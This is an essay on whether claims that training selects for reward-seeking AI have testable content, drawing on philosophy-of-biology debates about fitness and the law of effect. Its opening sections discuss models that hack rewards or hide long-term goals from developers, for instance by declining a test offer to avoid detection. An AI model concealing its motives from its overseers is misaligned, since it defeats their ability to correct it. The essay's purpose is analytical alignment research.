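# Whether claims about optimisation pressure in training have empirical content

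## What claims about optimisation pressure say, and how to test them for content

Optimisation pressure is the tendency of a training process to change an AI model in the direction of a better score. Developers of modern AI systems run an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise a measure of success (reward) or lower a measure of error (loss), rather than writing the behaviour by hand. People often predict what the finished system will be like from this fact alone, arguing that because training favours whatever scores well, trained systems will have traits that score well. Evolutionary biology has an argument of the same form, and critics have long complained that "the survival of the fittest" is true by definition and predicts nothing.

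One common version of the argument holds that training on reward selects for models that pursue reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems aim at, compares this claim with two competing views. On the first, reward "chisels" a set of context-specific habits into the model. On the second, the model ends up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal and scores well because doing so serves that goal. The essay points out that all three views have the same support, since a model with any of these motives would behave in ways that earn high reward. That support therefore can't show which view is correct.

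It is also hard to name an observation that would refute the claim. If a trained model scores badly, a defender can reply that training was too short. If it scores well but passes up an easy chance to cheat, the defender can say that it may never have come across cheating during training. If it turns out to care about passing tests but not about reward, the defender can say that the two always went together in training, so it was really pursuing reward all along. Any of these replies may be correct in a given case. But if the defender is willing to give whichever reply fits the result, no result can count against the claim. Since the empirical content of a claim is what it rules out, this claim so far has none.

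### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

A model's policy is the rule, set by its parameters, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model, the situation is the text so far, and each action is the next word or piece of a word. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in a loop. The model picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, and a grader assigns a number, the reward, to what the model did. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that stands in for a human judge. An update rule then shifts the parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more probable in similar situations, and the loop repeats.

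Reward enters in that last step, as a number in the formula for changing the parameters. The model need not perceive it, and the formula doesn't refer to motives. If a cleaning robot gets reward for reaching for trash when trash is near, the update strengthens whatever circuits made it reach, and those may be circuits that recognise trash and have nothing to do with reward. The update also applies only to actions the model took. The same essay suggests that many current models finish reinforcement learning without adopting certain reward hacks (ways to collect reward without doing the task as intended) that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

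The training loop has parts that can vary separately: which actions the model tries, how the grader scores them, how much the update changes each parameter, and how chance affects any one run.

### Selection in a narrow and a broad sense

People disagree about whether this loop counts as selection. In the discussion beneath *Optimisation*, an online essay on the difference between selected and planned behaviour, one reader objected that gradient descent, the standard method for computing updates, has no pool of candidates and no culling. Another replied that one can view it as choosing among all the small steps available. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, does not require a population. Arthur's conditions are random variation, states that differ in how long they persist, and enough memory that each state persists about as well as the recent ones did. A single combination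 lock with 23 letter wheels can meet them. If someone spins it once a second and keeps every correct letter, the target phrase appears in about ten minutes, compared with an expected wait of around 10²⁵ years if they guess all 23 letters afresh each time. Arthur counts neural networks among the systems that meet these conditions.

Reydon (2025), in *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking*, gives a reason not to conclude much from the word either way. A concept such as natural selection gets its meaning from the theory around it, and if someone moves it into another field without that theory, it may not help explain or predict anything there. Whoever borrows it has to show, part by part, that the new process resembles the old one closely enough to support the same kind of explanation.

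Biologists use "selection" in two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* calls focused and capacious. Focused selection is the part of the evolutionary process in which differences in traits cause differences in reproductive success. Capacious selection is the whole cycle, in which variants arise, some out-reproduce others, and offspring inherit the traits responsible. In training, the focused sense covers only the scoring, where one behaviour scores higher than another because of how they differ. The capacious sense covers acting, scoring and updating, repeated until the run ends.

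A claim about training usually uses the capacious sense, since it concerns what the finished model will be like. The argument for it usually uses the focused sense, because somebody has worked out that a reward-pursuing model would score well. Whether that advantage shapes the finished model depends on the rest of the cycle, and biology has clear cases where an advantage doesn't lead to further change. When organisms with two different versions of a gene do better than organisms with two copies of either one, the population moves to a stable mixture and stays there, although the differences in fitness (expected reproductive success) persist. In a training run, one behaviour may score higher than another by any margin and still never spread, because the model never tries it.

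### Four kinds of statement

Arguments about selection tend to run together statements that differ a good deal in what they rule out.

| Kind of statement | Example from biology | Example from training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical identity | The change in a trait's average is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term (the Price equation). | The change in the parameters is the sum of a scaled push, a bias and noise. |
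| General selection principle | Fitter variants tend to become more common. | Patterns inside a model tend to gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward. |
| Model with its quantities filled in | With fitnesses of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for the three genotypes, a gene variant goes from 50% to 56% in a generation. | With rewards of 1 and 0 for two actions and a learning rate of 1, the better action goes from 50% to 56% in an average update. |
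| Prediction about one system | Long-legged wolves will be more common in this forest in fifty years. | This coding agent, on learning that its grader runs only three tests, will write code that passes those three and fails on other inputs. |

The Price equation is an identity, so no observation could count against it. It splits any change in a population's average trait into a part associated with differences in offspring number and a part that arises between parent and offspring, and it holds even when survival was entirely due to luck. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) reports a similarly general formula, due to Frank: Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ, where θ stands for the parameters, *f* for the push, *M* for how the process scales it, *b* for bias and ξ for noise. Gradient descent, Newton's method, Bayesian updating and natural selection all fit this formula, which makes it useful for comparing methods.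 But it yields no forecast until someone specifies *M*, *f*, *b* and ξ for the case at hand.

A general selection principle has slightly more content. It rules out a world in which fitter variants regularly become less common, provided we can tell which variants are fitter without waiting to see which ones spread. Arthur also discusses processes that don't qualify as cumulative selection, because the category would be irrelevant if it included every process of change. But showing that a process qualifies shows only that it could plausibly build up adaptations, and any further detail has to come from the particular process.

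Numbers enter with the model. Take the simplest possible policy, with two actions and a single parameter θ. The probability of the better action is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the average update under basic reinforcement learning is

Δθ = η *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards of the two actions and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With rewards of 1 and 0 and η = 1, a policy that starts at *p* = 0.5 moves to 0.56. A policy that starts at 0.9 moves only to 0.91. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a genetic case with much the same pattern: under fixed fitnesses, a gene variant goes from 0.5 to 0.56 in one generation, but from 0.9 only to 0.92.

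These figures show that "pressure" is ambiguous. The rewards and the fitnesses never change, so on one reading the pressure is constant. On another reading, the pressure is the effect that those fixed advantages have at a given moment, and it shrinks as the better variant takes over. The Encyclopedia finds the corresponding readings of "selection" in two standard formalisms of evolutionary theory and judges them incompatible. The fixed advantage is the safer measure for testing because one can often determine it before the run, whereas a measure based on how far the policy actually moved already includes the outcome.

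A general principle needs auxiliary assumptions before it can yield a prediction about one system. Consider reward-seeking, meaning behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons to expect it. Reward is a simple goal, and pursuing it takes no unnecessary instrumental reasoning about how it serves some further aim. Both reasons are assumptions about inductive bias, a learner's tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Neither follows from the fact that reward-seekers score well, and Redwood Research adds that the same assumptions make various neighbouring motives plausible too. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of how reward-seeking emerges, depends on another assumption: a broadly useful pattern such as reward-seeking can gain from varied training if an update in one environment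 carries over to the others.

### Testing against a rival

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argues that evidence bears on a hypothesis only by comparison with another hypothesis. Brigandt explains the reasoning in *Critical Notice*, a review of Sober's book *Evidence and Evolution* (2008). In deductive logic, an observation refutes any theory that forbids it, but an observation doesn't refute a theory just by being improbable under it. Every sequence of a hundred tosses of a fair coin has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰, so the improbability of the sequence that occurs is no evidence that the coin is unfair. Observation *O* favours hypothesis *H*₁ over a rival *H*₂ if *H*₁ makes *O* more probable than *H*₂ does, that is, if P(*O* | *H*₁) > P(*O* | *H*₂).

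A hypothesis may be testable against one rival but not another. Sober's example is the claim that a certain page contains an odd number of letters. Counting the letters tests this against the claim that the number is even, but not against the claim that a demon deceives us into believing that the number is odd.

Motives in AI systems raise the same difficulty. A high training score may favour reward-seeking over the hypothesis that the model learned nothing, but not over the hypothesis that the model scores well to serve a long-term goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observes that the best-scoring motives of every kind lead to the same behaviour in training, and that the differences show in deployment. A test therefore needs a situation in which the rival hypotheses assign different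 probabilities to the model's behaviour. The original essay describes one called an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that seeks reward accepts, even though this shows developers a trait they will try to remove, while a model that seeks influence in deployment declines in order to keep its motives hidden.

Even here, the verdict is reliable only if the model believes the offer and the tester has specified which reward counts. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* distinguishes models that maximise reward on the current training episode from models that maximise it for a wider "self", such as all models that share the same weights. A model with the wider aim might turn down the offer to protect later reward, and a tester who considered only the single episode would wrongly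 conclude that it did not pursue reward at all.

Sober's remedy is to require evidence for the auxiliary assumptions that is independent of both the hypothesis under test and the observation used to test it. His standard example of a hypothesis that fails this requirement is the bare claim of intelligent design, that some intelligence somehow influenced the history of life. This claim alone assigns no probability to any observation. Assumptions about the designer's aims and abilities would supply probabilities, but the only evidence for them is the organisms that the hypothesis is supposed to explain. A claim that a model has some trait because the trait scored well has the same problem when the only evidence that the trait scored well is that the model has it.

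Independent evidence is often hard to find in biology too. To judge whether selection or drift (change due to chance) better explains a trait's average in one species, a biologist has to make assumptions about the ancestral state, the value that selection favours and the strength of both processes, and the conclusion nearly always depends on those assumptions. Sober instead asks a weaker question, such as why bears in colder climates tend to have longer fur. Comparing species can help answer that without knowledge of the ancestral fur length or the population sizes. Similarly, machine learning researchers could train copies of one model against different rewards and compare them. This would isolate the effect of the difference in reward and leave aside much of what the copies share.

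Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, objects that Sober's restrictions on auxiliary assumptions are so weak that almost every theory counts as testable. If Lutz is right, showing that a claim about optimisation pressure is testable against some alternative, given some assumptions, establishes little. One also has to ask how much of the claim's prediction follows from the assumptions alone.

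### Four questions for any such claim

The same questions apply whether the claim concerns finches, laboratory animals or language models.

1. Can one measure the pressure without looking at its outcome? A reward function exists before training starts, and an engineer can sometimes estimate an animal's running speed from its legs. A pressure that someone infers from the trait it supposedly produced offers no such check.
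2. What is the rival hypothesis? For reward-seeking it might be another motive that scores as well, or habits left over from earlier training, and evidence against one of these may be worthless against the other.
3. What result did the claim rule out? The answer should name something that could really have happened, preferably something that the claimant named beforehand.
4. Which assumption did the predicting? One way to find out is to take the selection principle away and see whether the forecast still follows from what remains about variation, updating and inductive bias.

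## Survival of the fittest and the charge of tautology

The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864 to sum up Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection. If the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that survive, the phrase means only that survivors survive, which would be true however life had turned out. Explanations of particular cases can be circular in the same way. If a biologist says that dark moths spread through a wood because they were fitter, but her only evidence that they were fitter is that they spread, she has not explained why they spread.

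In later editions of *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin adopted the phrase "survival of the fittest" and called it "more accurate" than his own term, "natural selection", in a passage that the natural science institute SENSRI quotes. But his argument didn't depend on the phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads his claim as causal: when organisms differ in ways that affect their ability to survive and reproduce, they will probably reproduce at different rates. This is stronger than saying that different variants sometimes reproduce at different rates, which leaves open whether the variation contributed to the difference.

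Complaints about tautology were common in the 1960s and 1970s. *Dogma and Doubt* (Brady, 1982) lists ten critics who made the complaint between 1962 and 1976. The most prominent doubter was Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. In his 1974 autobiography, he described Darwinism as a metaphysical research programme and not a testable theory. By 1978 he had changed his mind. He now held that the theory can be stated so that it is far from tautological, and that in this form it is testable and even has exceptions, because not everything that evolves is useful.

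A theory that is not a tautology can still be impossible to refute. In *Natural Selection and the Criteria by Which a Theory Is Judged*, Brady argues that natural selection is not a tautology in any version that recognises a causal interaction between organism and environment. He thinks most of the recent critics understood this and were objecting that biologists apply the theory in a way that nothing could falsify. The claim that a bird's crest somehow helps it survive is causal and might be false, but a defender can find a reply to any result, as can a defender of the claim that training produces reward-seekers. Most replies to the charge of tautology deal with the definition of fitness, so they answer that charge more directly than the complaint about falsifiability.

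### Expected and actual offspring

The most widely accepted reply changes the definition. Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed that fitness is a propensity, a probabilistic disposition to leave offspring in a given environment. One calculates it by multiplying each possible number of offspring by its probability and adding up the results:

fitness = Σ *k* · P(*k* offspring)

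A coin has a propensity of this kind. A fair coin may land heads seven times in ten tosses, but its chance of heads is still one half, because that chance depends on the coin and how people toss it, not on the results. In the same way, an organism can be fit and still leave no offspring.

Suppose an imaginary insect comes in two types. An insect of type A has a one in three chance of leaving six offspring and otherwise leaves none, so its expected number is two. An insect of type B always leaves one. Type A is twice as fit, but two times out of three, a single A leaves fewer offspring than a single B. The statement that the fitter of two organisms leaves more offspring is therefore no longer true by definition, and in this example it is usually false.

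The new definition removes the crude circle but gives the general principle little content. Cooper (1988), in *Fitness and Explanation*, states the principle roughly as the claim that if one organism is fitter than another in their common environment, it will probably contribute more offspring. Cooper calls this virtually analytic, meaning true by virtue of its terms, because under the new definition it becomes the claim that an organism with a higher expected number of offspring will probably have a higher actual number. Even this wording is too strong, since insect A has a higher expected number than insect B but probably leaves fewer offspring. The principle is secure if it is restricted to expectations or to large groups. A thousand As will leave about 2,000 offspring, with a standard deviation of about 90, against exactly 1,000 from a thousand Bs. But this follows from the mathematics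 of probability, and a biologist could work it out without observing any insects.

The gap between expectation and outcome also matters in real populations. *Empirical adaptationism revisited* (Zhang, 2022) cites a standard approximation in population genetics, according to which the chance that a rare beneficial mutation escapes loss through drift is about twice its selective advantage. A new mutation that raises expected offspring by 1% therefore has about a 2% chance of surviving in the long run, so the fitter variant usually disappears. Which variants spread is, on its own, a poor guide to which ones were fitter.

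Cooper questions what a propensity can explain. If a rare variant is disposed to take over a population but dies out instead, it is hard to see how the disposition caused or explained its extinction. Whatever did cause or explain it, such as the animal's legs, its colouring or the predators nearby, also accounts for the disposition. Cooper concludes that propensities explain only as far as we understand what underlies them, so the theory's explanatory promise depends on specific models of how organisms and environments interact.

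Finding out what the propensities are is also a practical problem. Offspring counts are the obvious evidence, but they can mislead, and not only when samples are small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two genotypes of a plant that don't differ in any respect relevant to reproduction when they grow in the same place. Their seeds fall at random on two kinds of soil, one high in lead, and by chance most of one genotype's seeds land on the soil with lead. That genotype produces fewer flowers, less pollen and fewer seeds. In another patch, one genotype sprouts faster, shades its neighbours and sets more seed. The counts might be the same in both patches, but only the second is a case of selection.

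Biologists separate such cases with "common garden" experiments, in which they grow the genotypes together in conditions as uniform as possible. If the difference disappears, the soil caused it. These experiments provide independent evidence about fitness. Without that evidence, the propensity interpretation would do little more than clarify a definition.

### A principle with no biological content

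Brandon accepted that the general principle is empty and argued that this does no harm. In a passage that Cooper quotes, he wrote that the principle of natural selection "has no biological content yet still is the most important part of the theory". He and Beatty described evolutionary theory as a schema, a form with blanks that biologists fill in case by case. The theory's claims about living things are in the completed versions, which may draw on many other fields.

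Bernard Kettlewell's study of peppered moths illustrates how much the filling-in involves. In the 1950s, he marked dark and light moths, released them in polluted and unpolluted woods, and recaptured them three days later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds two hypothetical cases on his method. In both, a biologist releases equal numbers of dark and light moths in a polluted wood, where most tree trunks are dark. She recaptures twice as many dark moths as light ones, because birds found the light ones more easily. In the first case, the two forms are otherwise equal. The biologist uses this ratio, the genetics of wing colour and the date when the pollution began to calculate how common each form should be by now, and the count agrees with her calculation.

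In the second case everything is the same except that light caterpillars survive twice as often as dark ones. From equal starting numbers, two light moths reach adulthood for every dark one, but the birds then cancel that advantage, so neither form gains. The three-day experiment gives the same result in both woods, so a biologist who put its figure straight into the principle would make a wrong forecast for the second wood. No one would blame the principle, because the mistake would be her assumption, perhaps made without noticing, that light and dark caterpillars survived equally well. Kettlewell did many supporting studies to justify his own inference.

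The schema view describes this kind of research well, but philosophers in the 1980s disputed whether it also makes natural selection a theory. Alexander Rosenberg objected that the filled-in versions have nothing in common, since the features that make a cockroach fit are unlike those that make a zebra fit, and no list of physical features covers both. He therefore considered the propensity interpretation a placeholder and not a real definition. He also held that a theory explains through laws, and that we could state no laws about what makes organisms fit in general. He proposed leaving "fitness" undefined, as a basic term of the theory, and treating the principle as a law of nature.

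Elliott Sober replied that this wouldn't remove the problem. Even if fitness has no definition, we might still know a priori, without observation, that fitter organisms tend to outreproduce less fit ones. Sober agreed that no law connects fitness to physical features across all organisms, but he looked for more abstract regularities, such as what selection on cockroaches has in common with selection on zebras. He allowed that the physical details of any one selection process explain as much as fitness does, though he thought fitness was useful for comparing processes.

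This answer leaves the principle useful for comparison, but only if there are interesting things to say at the abstract level. On a related approach, the theory only defines a kind of system, and the empirical claim is that some real population is a system of that kind. Cooper similarly worries that it isn't obvious how being told this advances our understanding. It might do so if the definition has consequences that nobody had noticed, as the sex-ratio models below do.

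Shimony (1989), in *The non-existence of a principle of natural selection*, goes further than Brandon and denies that there is any such principle. He argues that every candidate can be fully divided into a statement about the sources of fitness and a statement about its consequences, leaving nothing for a separate principle to add. The sources are local circumstances and laws from other sciences, such as the optics of camouflage or the mechanics of running. The consequences follow from probability theory.

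Shimony and Brandon disagree less than they seem to, since both locate the biological content in the particular case and regard the general part as mathematics. They differ on whether the general part deserves to be called the core of the theory, and no observation of moths would help to decide that. Either way, the practical advice for someone who wants a forecast is to find the sources of fitness. Shimony's division is still a useful check. If someone claims that a trait evolved "because selection favoured it" without identifying any sources of fitness, the explanation contains only probability theory.

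### Conditionals that need no observation

Sober holds that some causal models in evolutionary theory are true a priori and still scientifically valuable. His general principle is that if A is fitter than B, nothing else is making the population evolve, and offspring always inherit their parents' version of the trait, then we should expect A to become more common. He makes the same claim about more specific models. For example, if lions kill slow zebras more successfully than fast ones, and nothing else affects zebras' fitness, then fast zebras are fitter than slow ones. Sober holds that this conditional is a priori, although it is an empirical matter whether zebras and lions exist and whether speed is heritable. He contrasts such models with Newtonian mechanics, which is general and empirical.

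Díez and Lorenzano (2015), in *Are natural selection explanatory models a priori?*, report an objection from Marc Lange and Alexander Rosenberg, who allow that some unspecific causal claims may be a priori, such as that fitter organisms tend to increase. They deny that any a priori claim picks out a particular causal factor. To be fit is to have some features or other that help an organism reproduce, and the causal powers belong to those features, such as speed or camouflage. Díez and Lorenzano agree, but observe that this doesn't settle whether specific models, like the one about zebras, are a priori.

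They argue by considering what Sober could mean. Perhaps he means that the conclusion of a selection model follows logically from its premises. It does, but the same holds in physics. If a body starts at rest, there is no friction, and its weight equals its mass times its acceleration (*mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*²), it follows without any experiment that the body falls a distance *s* = ½*gt*² in time *t*. If that kind of necessity makes a model a priori, then many models in mechanics are a priori too.

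Sober anticipated this and replied that the premises about the falling body include a law, whereas the premises of a selection model describe only the starting conditions and the setting. Díez and Lorenzano answer that such premises are never enough. To infer from the presence of lions and fast zebras that the proportion of fast zebras will grow, one also needs the premises that zebras escape lions by running and that escaping predators helps an animal reproduce, and neither describes a starting condition. They add that if selection models described only starting conditions and settings, different models would have nothing adaptive in common. The claim that they have nothing adaptive in common was part of a separate attack on the theory by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which Sober (2010) set out to refute in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*.

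A defender of Sober could say that the missing premises are themselves a priori. "If John is a bachelor, John is unmarried" needs the further premise that bachelors are unmarried, which nobody needs a survey to establish. Díez and Lorenzano (2017) reject the comparison in *¿Son a priori los modelos explicativos de la selección natural?*, a later Spanish version of their argument. People learned that zebras escape by running from watching them, and we also learn from experience that stronger males father more offspring, where they do.

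Some of this disagreement comes from where each side states the empirical assumption. Sober's "if" clause already includes the fact that lions kill slow zebras more often. Díez and Lorenzano start with the assumption that lions are the only predators, so they need a premise about running to reach the same point. One can make nearly any model a priori by putting enough empirical assumptions into its "if" clause, but one still has to find out whether the clause is true of the Serengeti. Sober can accept this, since he doesn't claim that the facts about zebras are a priori. But it follows that a model's a priori status is no evidence that it applies anywhere.

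Díez and Lorenzano replace Sober's account with a "guiding principle" that a heritable trait that helps its bearer perform some adaptive function will, other things being equal, become more common. Each model specifies the trait, the function and the setting. For example, zebras run to avoid lions, moths blend in to avoid birds, and a giraffe with a longer neck reaches more food. Newton's second law has a similar role, since it relates force to acceleration but leaves open which forces act on a given body. On this account, the selection principle resembles an accepted scientific law, but neither can predict anything until these details are specified.

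### Whether the dispute is over

Philosophers of biology had largely stopped arguing about tautology by the 1990s. Campbell and Robert (2005), in *The structure of evolution by natural selection*, claim that they dropped the question without having settled it. They examine six reasons for thinking it settled and find them all inadequate:

- the principle is only a rule of method;
- scientific theories may contain tautologies;
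- the scope of the principle has shrunk;
- theories are collections of models and not exceptionless laws;
- most people now accept the propensity interpretation;
- philosophers have given up the old demand that every meaningful statement be verifiable, or that every concept be defined by how one measures it.

Several of these are reasons to think that the charge is true but doesn't matter. A theory can contain tautologies, as physics contains arithmetic, but that is reassuring only if the rest of the theory has empirical content. As the example of the two insects showed, the crude version of the slogan is not trivial under the propensity interpretation, but a careful version still follows from probability theory. Campbell and Robert also reject Brandon's formulation, which they think seriously misrepresents how evolution by natural selection works. They propose treating the principle as a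 model.

A defender might give up the principle and make a broader claim about nature instead, that selection is the main cause of evolution. Darwin wrote in 1859 that it had been "the main but not exclusive means of modification". This claim is not a tautology, because drift or some other process might have been the main cause. Zhang nevertheless doubts that anyone can test it without making arbitrary choices. For example, a trait might have three variants, the best two of them new and rare. Chance eliminates the best, and selection then spreads the second best through the population. Had chance spared the best variant, selection would have spread that one instead. Both processes were essential to the outcome, and Zhang sees no sensible way to declare one more important. A similar problem arises when a single gene has one helpful and one harmful effect, and the harmful effect spreads because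 the helpful one outweighs it.

To show that such cases are rare, biologists would need a representative sample of all traits, and Zhang argues that "all traits" is too poorly defined to sample from. His objection applies to claims about how important selection is across all of life, but not to a model of one trait in one species, where a biologist can measure the relevant quantities and calculate what should follow.

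### Sex ratios: an abstract model with a risky prediction

Sober's favourite example of an a priori model is R. A. Fisher's account of why so many species produce sons and daughters in about equal numbers. It needs only a few premises: mating is random across the population, a son takes as much of a mother's resources to raise as a daughter, and mothers pass on their tendency to produce one sex or the other, with some variation. The more offspring that children of one sex leave on average, the more grandchildren a mother gains from each child of that sex, and mothers who gain more grandchildren become more common.

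The equal sex ratio follows because every child has one father and one mother. Suppose a generation of 100 males and 300 females has 1,200 young. The males average 12 each and the females 4, so a mother of ten sons can expect 120 grandchildren and a mother of ten daughters only 40. Tendencies to produce sons therefore spread until the ratio reaches 50:50, where the advantage disappears. Sober calls this a mathematical truth when stated carefully, which seems right.

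An equal sex ratio is weak evidence for selection, though, because the mechanism of inheritance also predicts it. In mammals, half of a father's sperm carry an X chromosome and half carry a Y, which by itself produces roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters. A better test would use a case where Fisher's reasoning predicts a different ratio.

In 1967, W. D. Hamilton described a case in which mating is not random across the population. Suppose that *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in a patch, such as the body of a host insect. Their young mate with one another there, and only the mated daughters leave to found new patches. Brothers then compete for the same few mates, so a mother with many sons gains little from an additional son. She also has fewer daughters for her sons to mate with.

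Let *x* be the proportion of sons in one mother's brood and *y* the proportion among the other mothers. Counting her own daughters, plus the matings that her sons obtain, her success per egg is

*W* = (1 − *x*) + [*x* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*)] · [(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*)]

The first term stands for her daughters. The second multiplies her sons' share of all the males in the patch by the number of females available. At a stable ratio, no mother can do better by departing from what the others do. Setting the derivative of *W* with respect to *x* to zero, and then setting *x* equal to *y*, gives

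*x* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n*)

With two mothers on a patch, the favoured proportion of sons is one quarter. Suppose each lays 20 eggs and every mother in the population starts out producing 10 sons and 10 daughters. Each scores 10 for her daughters and 10 for her sons' matings, or 20 in all. A mother who produces 5 sons and 15 daughters scores 15 for her daughters and about 8.3 for her sons, who get a third of the matings with the patch's 25 females. Her total is about 23.3, so her tendency spreads. When every mother produces 5 sons and 15 daughters, each scores 30, and a mother who goes back to 10 sons scores only about 26.7.

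Wasps need a correction because of how they inherit genes. Their daughters come from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, while sons come from unfertilised eggs and have only their mother's. When a female mates with her brother, the genes he contributes to her daughters are partly copies of her own, which makes those daughters more valuable as carriers of her genes. Her sons have no father, so nothing similar happens to them. The calculation must therefore give daughters extra weight, by a factor of 2*n*/(2*n* − 1), and the predicted proportion of sons becomes

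*x* = (*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1) / [*n*(4*n* − 1)]

| Mothers sharing a patch | Sons, without the correction | Sons, with wasp inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 45% | 43.8% |

For a lone mother, 0% means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters, because the daughters in a brood without males would leave no descendants. As the number of mothers grows, both formulas approach Fisher's 50%.

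These predictions are risky because they rule out an equal sex ratio in small groups. They also rule out a ratio that stays the same however many mothers share the patch, which is what we would expect if wasps fertilised a fixed proportion of their eggs. In 1980 the biologist John Werren published a test on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp whose young develop inside fly pupae. The test used a version of the model in which two mothers lay eggs on the same host, one after the other, and their broods differ in size.

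Suppose, for example, that the first mother has left 5 sons and 15 daughters, and the second has only 2 eggs to lay. Without the correction for wasp inheritance, two daughters would score 2, a son and a daughter about 3.7, and two sons, who would get two sevenths of the matings with 15 females, about 4.3. The theory therefore implies that she should lay only sons, although mothers in this species otherwise lay mostly daughters. Werren found that second mothers did produce a larger proportion of sons when their own broods were small relative to the first. A theory that only summarised the usual sex ratio of the species would have given no reason to expect this shift.

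None of this comes from the premise that more successful tendencies spread, taken alone. The same premise leads to 50% in Fisher's model, to about 21% for two wasps with equal broods, and to all sons for a latecomer with two eggs. The differences come from assumptions that somebody has to check by looking at the animals:

- *Where mating happens.* If males often fly off and mate elsewhere, brothers compete less and the expected proportion of sons moves back towards one half.
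- *How many mothers share a patch, and how many eggs each lays.* A biologist who takes two broods for one, or treats unequal broods as equal, will compare her counts with the wrong figure.
- *What each sex costs.* If a son took twice as much food to raise as a daughter, even Fisher's model would no longer give equal numbers.
- *Whether mothers can vary the ratio and pass on the tendency.* Wasps can, in principle, control the sex of an egg by fertilising it or not. If no heritable variation in this behaviour had ever arisen, selection would have had nothing to work on.

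The premise about success is still needed. Without it, the facts about mating, brood sizes and inheritance give no reason to expect wasp mothers to produce the ratio that leaves them the most descendants.

If the sex ratios of the broods had not matched the prediction, the algebra would still have been valid, and the biologist would have had to ask which assumption failed for these wasps. She could check the assumptions independently of the sex ratio by watching where the males mate or by counting the mothers. If she instead inferred the number of mothers from the sex ratio and then claimed that the ratio fitted the theory, her reasoning would have the circularity that critics found in Spencer's phrase.

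## The law of effect and the charge of circularity

Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest", also had a theory of how an individual animal learns. As Postman (1947) summarises it in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, an animal with a problem moves more or less at random until a movement succeeds. The pleasure of success opens up the nerve paths that produced the movement, so the animal makes it more easily next time. Spencer assumed that natural selection had already made beneficial things pleasant and harmful things unpleasant.

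The psychologist Edward Thorndike turned this idea into the law of effect and tested it for decades. In his 1911 version, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more likely when the situation recurs, and those closely followed by discomfort become less likely. He defined a satisfying state of affairs by the animal's behaviour, not its feelings, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep.

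Postman thought this definition risked being circular. He wrote that a critic could reword it as "The animal does what it does because it does it", though he thought this was probably not quite fair. But psychologists usually find out whether something satisfies an animal by seeing whether the animal learns to get it, and they can't then cite satisfaction as the cause of that learning. Thorndike and his colleagues made no serious attempt to get separate evidence of satisfaction. They assumed that hearing the word "Right" or winning a little money satisfied the people in their experiments.

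Another psychologist, Ernest Hilgard, did not think the law was circular, because one can observe what an animal seeks and avoids without teaching it anything. Such observations would be independent evidence of what satisfies the animal, just as common garden experiments provide independent evidence of fitness. But B. F. Skinner and others had replaced the idea of satisfaction with that of a reinforcer, which they defined as a stimulus that strengthens the response it follows. This definition looks more circular than Thorndike's.

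### Meehl's answer

Paul Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, accepted Skinner's definition and argued that the law has content anyway. He first explained that people doubt this because some change always follows a response, if only the feeling of having moved. Whenever a response becomes stronger, that change can be called the reinforcer, so the law seems unable to fail.

Meehl then imagined a scientist from Mars who knows nothing of hunger or pleasure and watches a rat run a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists the things that happen on right turns but not on left turns. The rat gets closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, twists its body to the right, enters a box with knots in the wood, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds. He varies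 these one at a time with other rats and finds that only the seeds matter, mainly when the rat hasn't eaten for some time.

So far the Martian knows about only one response in one place, so he tries seeds as a reward for pressing levers, pulling chains and rolling marbles. They strengthen these responses too. Meehl calls a stimulus trans-situational if it strengthens every learnable response. A response is learnable if any experience can strengthen it, so the definition of "learnable" doesn't mention reinforcers. The Martian then tests other reinforcers and arrives at two general laws.

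| Statement | Status | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A reinforcer is a stimulus that strengthens at least one learnable response. | Definition | Nothing |
| Sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in a hungry rat. | Finding about one situation | Hungry rats find seeds on the right and don't turn right more often. |
| Sunflower seeds strengthen every learnable response in a hungry rat. | Generalisation about one reinforcer | Seeds fail to strengthen chain-pulling, which the rat can learn in other ways. |
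| All reinforcers are trans-situational. | Weak Law of Effect | Some stimulus strengthens one learnable response but not another. |
| All learning requires a trans-situational reinforcer. | Strong Law of Effect | An animal learns without one. |

The definition leaves open whether any reinforcers exist, just as a definition of "unicorn" leaves open whether there are unicorns. The Weak Law makes prediction possible. Once a psychologist has seen seeds strengthen right turns, she can predict that they will also strengthen chain-pulling in a rat that has never pulled a chain for them, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

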